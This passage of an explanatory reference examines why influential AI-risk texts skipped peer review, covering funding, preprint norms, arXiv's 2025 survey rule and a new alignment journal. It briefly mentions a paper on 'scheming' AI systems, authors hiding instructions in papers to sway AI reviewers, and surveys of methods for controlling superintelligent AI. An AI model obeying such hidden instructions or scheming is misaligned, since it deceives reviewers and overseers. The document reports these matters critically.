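The UK paper also relies openly on experts' standing. To show that many experts take loss of control seriously, it notes that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the two most cited computer scientists of all time. It also quotes a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by more than 100 AI professors and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published that statement a month before its much longer survey of the dangers, which the UK paper leaves out.

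The paper likewise cites Russell through a news article, in which he calls for a new approach to AI, rather than through TASRA. A government trying to establish that a concern is respectable can use a short statement from a famous scientist more easily than a taxonomy.

An author's standing only partly explains which texts reached policymakers. Hendrycks led the work on both *Unsolved Problems* and the survey, but the UK paper cites only *Unsolved Problems*. Carlsmith was far less famous than Russell, yet the paper cites Carlsmith's report and not Russell's taxonomy. The report was useful there because it set out an argument that the paper had to summarise. The official projects also included sceptics of such arguments, such as Narayanan and Garfinkel, so the organisers did not simply recruit supporters.

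Funding also played a part. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, which also started the superforecaster project, strengthened the community in 2022 by funding research, media and organisations. Open Philanthropy, which had employed Carlsmith, later changed its name to Coefficient Giving and funded the MIT repository. There is little reason to suspect interference, since the repository's team states that the funder had no role in the research and most of the 74 documents are unrelated to Carlsmith. But a funder that supports authors, reviewers and databases in the same small field can make a subject more visible, even if it doesn't tell anyone what to conclude.

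A proper test would compare each text with a similar one by an unknown, unfunded author. Nobody has made this comparison, and it would be difficult because few unknown authors can spend a year writing a report and then have a dozen experts review it.

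## Why the authors did not go through peer review

None of the authors seems to have said publicly why they skipped peer review. Hendrycks comes closest to an explanation in a footnote that he used, in almost the same words, in both of his 2023 papers, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and the co-authored *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. He writes that the paper is for a wide audience, unlike most of his writing, which is for empirical AI researchers.

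That explains the style, and conference reviewers who want experiments would probably not have liked stories about imaginary companies. But it can't be the whole explanation for the lack of peer review, because Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* for researchers, and those papers don't seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal either.

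The other authors said even less. Critch called TASRA an "arXiv draft", which might suggest he planned a later version, but he didn't say so. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended publishing their forecasting model quickly instead of polishing it further, but that defense didn't address peer review. Carlsmith had commissioned reviews and eventually published a chapter, so he did not avoid scrutiny.

There seems to be no public record of a journal or conference rejecting any of these texts. This is weak evidence that none were rejected, since NeurIPS, for example, keeps rejections private unless the authors choose to make them public. A fuller account of the authors' motives has to rely on what other researchers say about peer review and on how well their reasons fit each text.

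### The reasons researchers give

David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is now a professor at the University of Montreal. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he listed the three reasons AI safety researchers outside universities tend to give for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. As quoted in Transformer, they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy and nobody wants to do it.

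Transformer's late-2025 article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient also funds much of the research the article covers. The article is fairly critical of that research community, so there is no obvious sign that the funding softened it.

Krueger's list only partly fits the authors in this reference. Stuart Russell co-wrote the best-known AI textbook and knows how to write a paper. Hendrycks normally writes for empirical researchers. Not knowing the format is a more plausible obstacle for Carlsmith, a philosopher, though philosophy has its own journals. Any of them could have been too busy, but that is almost impossible to check.

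Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, that avoiding formal publication protects researchers from competition. Newcomers have to come and talk to them, and nobody with more experience turns up to show that the work is wrong or out of date. One reader replied that newcomers can follow a link and read the post. Another thought it much more likely that formal publication isn't worth the trouble, or that people exaggerate the trouble because formatting papers and answering referees is boring. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, only pointing out the incentives. The theory doesn't fit these texts, because they are all free to read and their authors worked hard to publicise them.

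Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in computing about why people post preprints in general and what bothers them about it.

| Reason or complaint | Academics who raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Preprints make work more visible | 13 |
| Peer review is poor or too strict | 11 |
| Preprint servers lack quality control | 10 |
| Posting preprints is normal in the field | 9 |
| Peer review is too slow | 7 |
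| Preprints get too little formal recognition | 5 |

The sample is small, and none of the interviews was about catastrophic risk. These academics were also mostly explaining why they post preprints, not why someone would never submit a paper for peer review.

### Speed

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone who expects human-level AI within two years might not want to be "standing around writing". But that is an objection to writing any paper, reviewed or not, and these overviews are very long.

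Zhou and colleagues heard about some delays much longer than three months. One academic had a paper rejected two years into the process, after a minor revision. Another waited almost two years after acceptance for an article to appear online.

*AI 2027* was the most time-sensitive of these texts. It came out on 3 April 2025 with predictions for the middle of that year. If it had gone that day to a conference that takes twenty weeks to decide, as NeurIPS did in 2026, the decision would have come in late August, when readers could already have checked the first predictions. Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070, so a delay of a few months would hardly have mattered. His chapter came out more than four years after the report.

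Slow review is a good reason to post a preprint first, but it does little to justify never submitting the paper, because authors can do both. NeurIPS allows preprints during review, and most computer science preprints are eventually published in a reviewed venue.

The remaining explanation is the time peer review takes from authors. One alignment researcher who replied to Krueger guessed that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut the other work they got done by half or more. This is only one person's guess, but authors do have to cut the text, learn the conventions of a field and satisfy referees whose comments they may find mistaken. An academic in the interviews complained that authors have to accommodate even comments that make no sense, and said that some end up preferring their arXiv version.

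### Length, genre and the lack of a venue

These works did not fit the formats of machine learning conferences. NeurIPS allows nine pages for the main text, and Carlsmith's report is more than five times as long. Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions, and in nine pages each would have got less than a third of a page, even without an introduction. *AI 2027* is a story with two endings, and these conferences don't review fiction.

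Broad papers can also be harder to get through peer review. One academic told Zhou and colleagues that reviewers tend to reject work that is too novel or too wide in scope. Another, who works on both AI and law, said that reviewers from each field often suggested submitting to the other. The same academic struggled to get three-page policy briefs into conferences and turned to arXiv and a personal blog instead. Of the experiences described in the interviews, this is probably the closest to that of someone writing about AI risk, which draws on machine learning, philosophy, economics and sometimes biology.

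*An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, a 2026 post by the team behind a new journal, makes a similar complaint about existing venues. The team says that traditional journals are slow and often lack knowledge of the AI alignment literature, while machine learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and often don't support work outside conventional computer science. It also says that workshops filter poorly and don't provide formal publications. The team had an interest in finding gaps that its own journal could fill, but its description agrees with what the academics told Zhou and colleagues.

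Still, suitable venues did exist for some of the arguments. *Philosophical Studies* published Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, and PNAS published a paper by biologists on much the same subject, so Hendrycks could at least have tried to get his natural selection argument into a journal. Carlsmith's argument appeared in an academic book after he cut it by more than half. The lack of a venue is a much better explanation for ARCHES, the overview and *AI 2027*, because none of them makes a single argument that a referee in one field could assess.

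### Careers and readers

Academics need peer-reviewed papers to get jobs, grants and tenure. Most of the authors here had less to gain from the months of extra work that review can take. Carlsmith worked for a funder, Hendrycks ran a non-profit, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI to start his own group. Russell was a professor, but already so well known that one more paper would have made little difference to his career. No author has given the lack of career benefit as a reason for skipping review, but it seems likely to have mattered.

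In AI, a preprint can also give researchers some of the standing that a journal article gives them in other fields. A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* said that in this field, having a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". One academic whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had published in prestigious venues, but her most cited work was the preprint of a workshop paper. Adam Gleave, founder of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference.

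This explanation fits the most famous texts very well. *AI 2027* reached the US vice president within two months of publication, and Hendrycks's natural selection argument was on TIME's website within about ten weeks of the preprint. A conference would not have given either more readers. Passing peer review might have made some readers trust the argument more, but an author who mainly wants to warn people could reasonably care more about reach.

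Paywalls are another reason to avoid some journals. An academic in the interviews pointed out that lawmakers usually don't have the subscriptions that universities pay for. They can read a free preprint even if a journal later publishes the paper behind a paywall.

### In defence of forums

A researcher who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong told Krueger that he had it backwards, and that other fields should make their publishing more like that of forums. On a forum, experts argue where anyone can read their objections. Referees usually write only for an editor and the authors, so readers never see most of their comments. The researcher also thought that waiting for referees greatly slowed the exchange of ideas.

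Another researcher, who works on both the brain and AI, had spent two years in alignment without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than would have if that time had gone into journal articles. When the researcher contacted authors about their papers, some said that perhaps only their collaborators and referees had ever read them so closely.

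A critic replied that hardly anybody is that energetic about contacting strangers, and that most people would be better off with reviewed papers, especially early in their careers, when they have no other record to show. The critic also warned that work posted on a forum can feel like progress even when referees would quickly see that it repeats something they already know.

The best argument on Krueger's side was that the author does the work of formal publication, while most of the benefit goes to other people, who get a clearer paper to build on. So each author can be right that it isn't worth the effort, and the field can still end up with too few reviewed papers. Krueger's opponents replied that thousands of academics already depend on publishing for their funding. They doubted that a dozen more would add much, and thought that the pressure to publish often leads academics to exaggerate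 their results or chase fashionable topics.

Within about two months of *AI 2027*'s release, titotal had critiqued its forecasting model more thoroughly than most referees would have. But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and TASRA don't seem to have received comparable scrutiny. The new journal's team writes that informally reviewed work often lacks deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. Peer review is slower and usually less public, but an editor has to find someone to read any promising submission, even an obscure one.

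### What skipping review cost

In November 2023 Tyler Cowen complained that the case for existential risk from AI lacked a body of peer-reviewed work comparable to that in climate science. He described the literature accurately, and a journal editor could have required the formal model he had already asked Hendrycks for.

The main reason to believe climate scientists is that people can compare their models' predictions with temperature records, not that referees approved their papers. No such record exists for AI takeovers, and peer review could not have produced one. Review could have made the arguments clearer and removed errors, such as Hendrycks's reversal of Hamilton's rule, but it could not have settled whether the risk was 1% or 80%. Cowen's complaint is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because Carlsmith's chapter and the journal articles on natural selection now exist, though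 the reviewed literature is still tiny compared with that of climate science.

Duplicated work is harder to demonstrate for overviews than for technical research. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They think the newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods. A referee who knew those methods would probably have pointed them out. Duplication is less serious in surveys of risk, since part of their purpose is to repeat what others have found.

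The loss of trust among academics is easier to see. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment and other work on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger had warned on LessWrong that claims made there led some established researchers to conclude that the forum's members were very confident but knew very little.

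It isn't clear how much peer review would have helped. Some academics disliked the claims themselves, or the community's social life, and acceptance at a conference would not have changed that. Officials seem to have minded the lack of review less, since the UK government's paper cited Carlsmith's report in the same way as journal articles. Skipping peer review therefore mostly harmed relations with other researchers, whom the problem lists of 2016 to 2022 were meant to win over.

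Outside referees can also help correct a bias that an author and his friends share. Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. A 2025 paper on "scheming" AI systems, quoted in Transformer, warned that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and that concerned researchers may read too much into what they see. The paper compared this danger to mistakes researchers made decades ago when they tried to teach language to apes.

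Peer review in computer science has its own problems, so the authors lost less by skipping it than they would have if it worked ideally. Referees are busy and unpaid, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has condemned this in its ethics rules and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from an AI. One of the academics interviewed found that most reviews were short, lacked detail and didn't help, and a referee who writes reviews like that would not have noticed a reversed inequality in an argument about kin selection.

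### arXiv's rule of October 2025

Until 2025, a computer scientist could post a survey on arXiv without ever submitting it for peer review. Now arXiv will probably reject a review article or position paper in computer science unless it comes with proof that it has passed peer review. According to 404 Media, language models had made review articles so quick to produce that arXiv was receiving hundreds a month, and it found many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Its volunteer moderators can't assess quality in depth, so arXiv now relies on journals and conferences to do it.

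arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an old policy. It had never officially accepted these types of paper, but moderators used to let some in when they were of academic interest and came from researchers they knew of. 404 Media at first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper that was still under review, and later corrected this. Ordinary research papers can still go up without review, including research on the effects of technology on society, as The Decoder points out.

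Hendrycks posted both of his 2023 papers under Computers and Society, one of arXiv's computer science categories, so the rule would apply to them today. Choosing a category about society doesn't exempt a paper, because the rule depends on whether the moderators regard it as research.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* would very likely be rejected if it were submitted to arXiv today without proof of review, because it reports no new results and is titled an overview. It is much better than an annotated bibliography, but arXiv now asks for that proof however good a survey is. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is a closer case. Hendrycks could call it research on the social effects of AI because it applies a theory from biology to a new subject, but a moderator could equally call it a position paper because it argues for a view without a model or an experiment.

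In 2023 moderators could let both papers in at their own discretion, and the author's name would have helped.

arXiv still lists whole books among the things it typically accepts, and the first chapter of Hendrycks's 603-page textbook contains most of the overview. Under the written policy, he could probably still post that text as part of the book but not by itself.

The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford's computer scientists to post papers that arXiv turns away and get a DOI immediately. Other authors can use their own websites, as the *AI 2027* team did very successfully. If many survey authors do this, their texts will get even less checking than arXiv's moderators gave them, and readers will lose the public record of earlier versions. arXiv's rule saves its moderators time, but it will produce more peer review only if somebody is willing to review these papers.

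### Tracks for position papers

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Neither track existed when Hendrycks and Critch released their 2023 papers, so the lack of a suitable venue was a better excuse for skipping peer review then than it would be now.

An author whose paper is accepted to one of these tracks can then post it on arXiv, but authors usually post a preprint before review. On a timetable like that of NeurIPS, a position paper would wait about twenty weeks before arXiv would accept it, and an author whose paper was rejected would have to start again at another venue. Authors would lose the early date stamp and quick feedback that make preprints attractive.

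The tracks suit a paper with one central claim, such as that competition will favour selfish AIs. They are less suitable for a survey of a dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and unsuitable for a narrative scenario.

### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the new journal for AI alignment research was open for submissions. At the time, its website listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet.

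The journal tries to fix several problems that researchers complain about. It pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and researchers can nominate themselves to review a paper that interests them. It also publishes each accepted paper with a reviewer's summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, so the public can see some of what the referees noticed. If authors can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording, they can withdraw the paper.

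In its early plans, the team gave one possible scale for the pay. For a paper of *p* pages, not counting appendices, an ordinary review would earn

100 + 20*p* dollars

An excellent review would earn twice that. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the public summary. Each reviewer of Carlsmith's report, which is about fifty pages long, would have earned $1,100, or $2,200 for excellent work, unless the editors capped the page count. The team had tried smaller payments at a conference in 2025, at a cost of about $850 per paper.

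Payment could make long texts less of a burden, since referees would no longer have to read fifty pages unpaid. But the team worried that outsiders might see it as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". The journal's money does come from philanthropic funds concerned with AI safety, and its advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jacob Tsimerman, Critch's co-author on the taxonomy of omnicidal futures. The senior editors, who decide on papers, include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Academics who distrust the AI safety community will probably wait to see which papers the editors reject before trusting the journal.

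The Alignment Journal requires a preprint on arXiv or a similar server, but *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. Without this exception, the requirement could have kept surveys from being submitted, because arXiv requires a journal to accept a survey before it is posted.

Most of the texts in this reference would have difficulty getting accepted there, though. The editors want work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI, and are currently unlikely to review papers on its governance or its effects on society. They reject surveys "without deep synthesis" and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, without sending them to referees. These criteria would probably exclude *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and certainly *AI 2027*.

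Carlsmith's report has a much better chance under the editors' stated criteria. They welcome moral philosophy and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", and the report fits that description well because it assigns a probability to each of its six premises. They also require authors to present serious caveats prominently, for instance in the abstract, so a referee could have pressed Carlsmith to say at the start what he meant by disempowerment.

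Surveys have some chance of passing peer review too. One of the four papers under review in October was an "anti-literature review", which covers the limitations of more than twenty proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. It had two of the three reviewers it needed.
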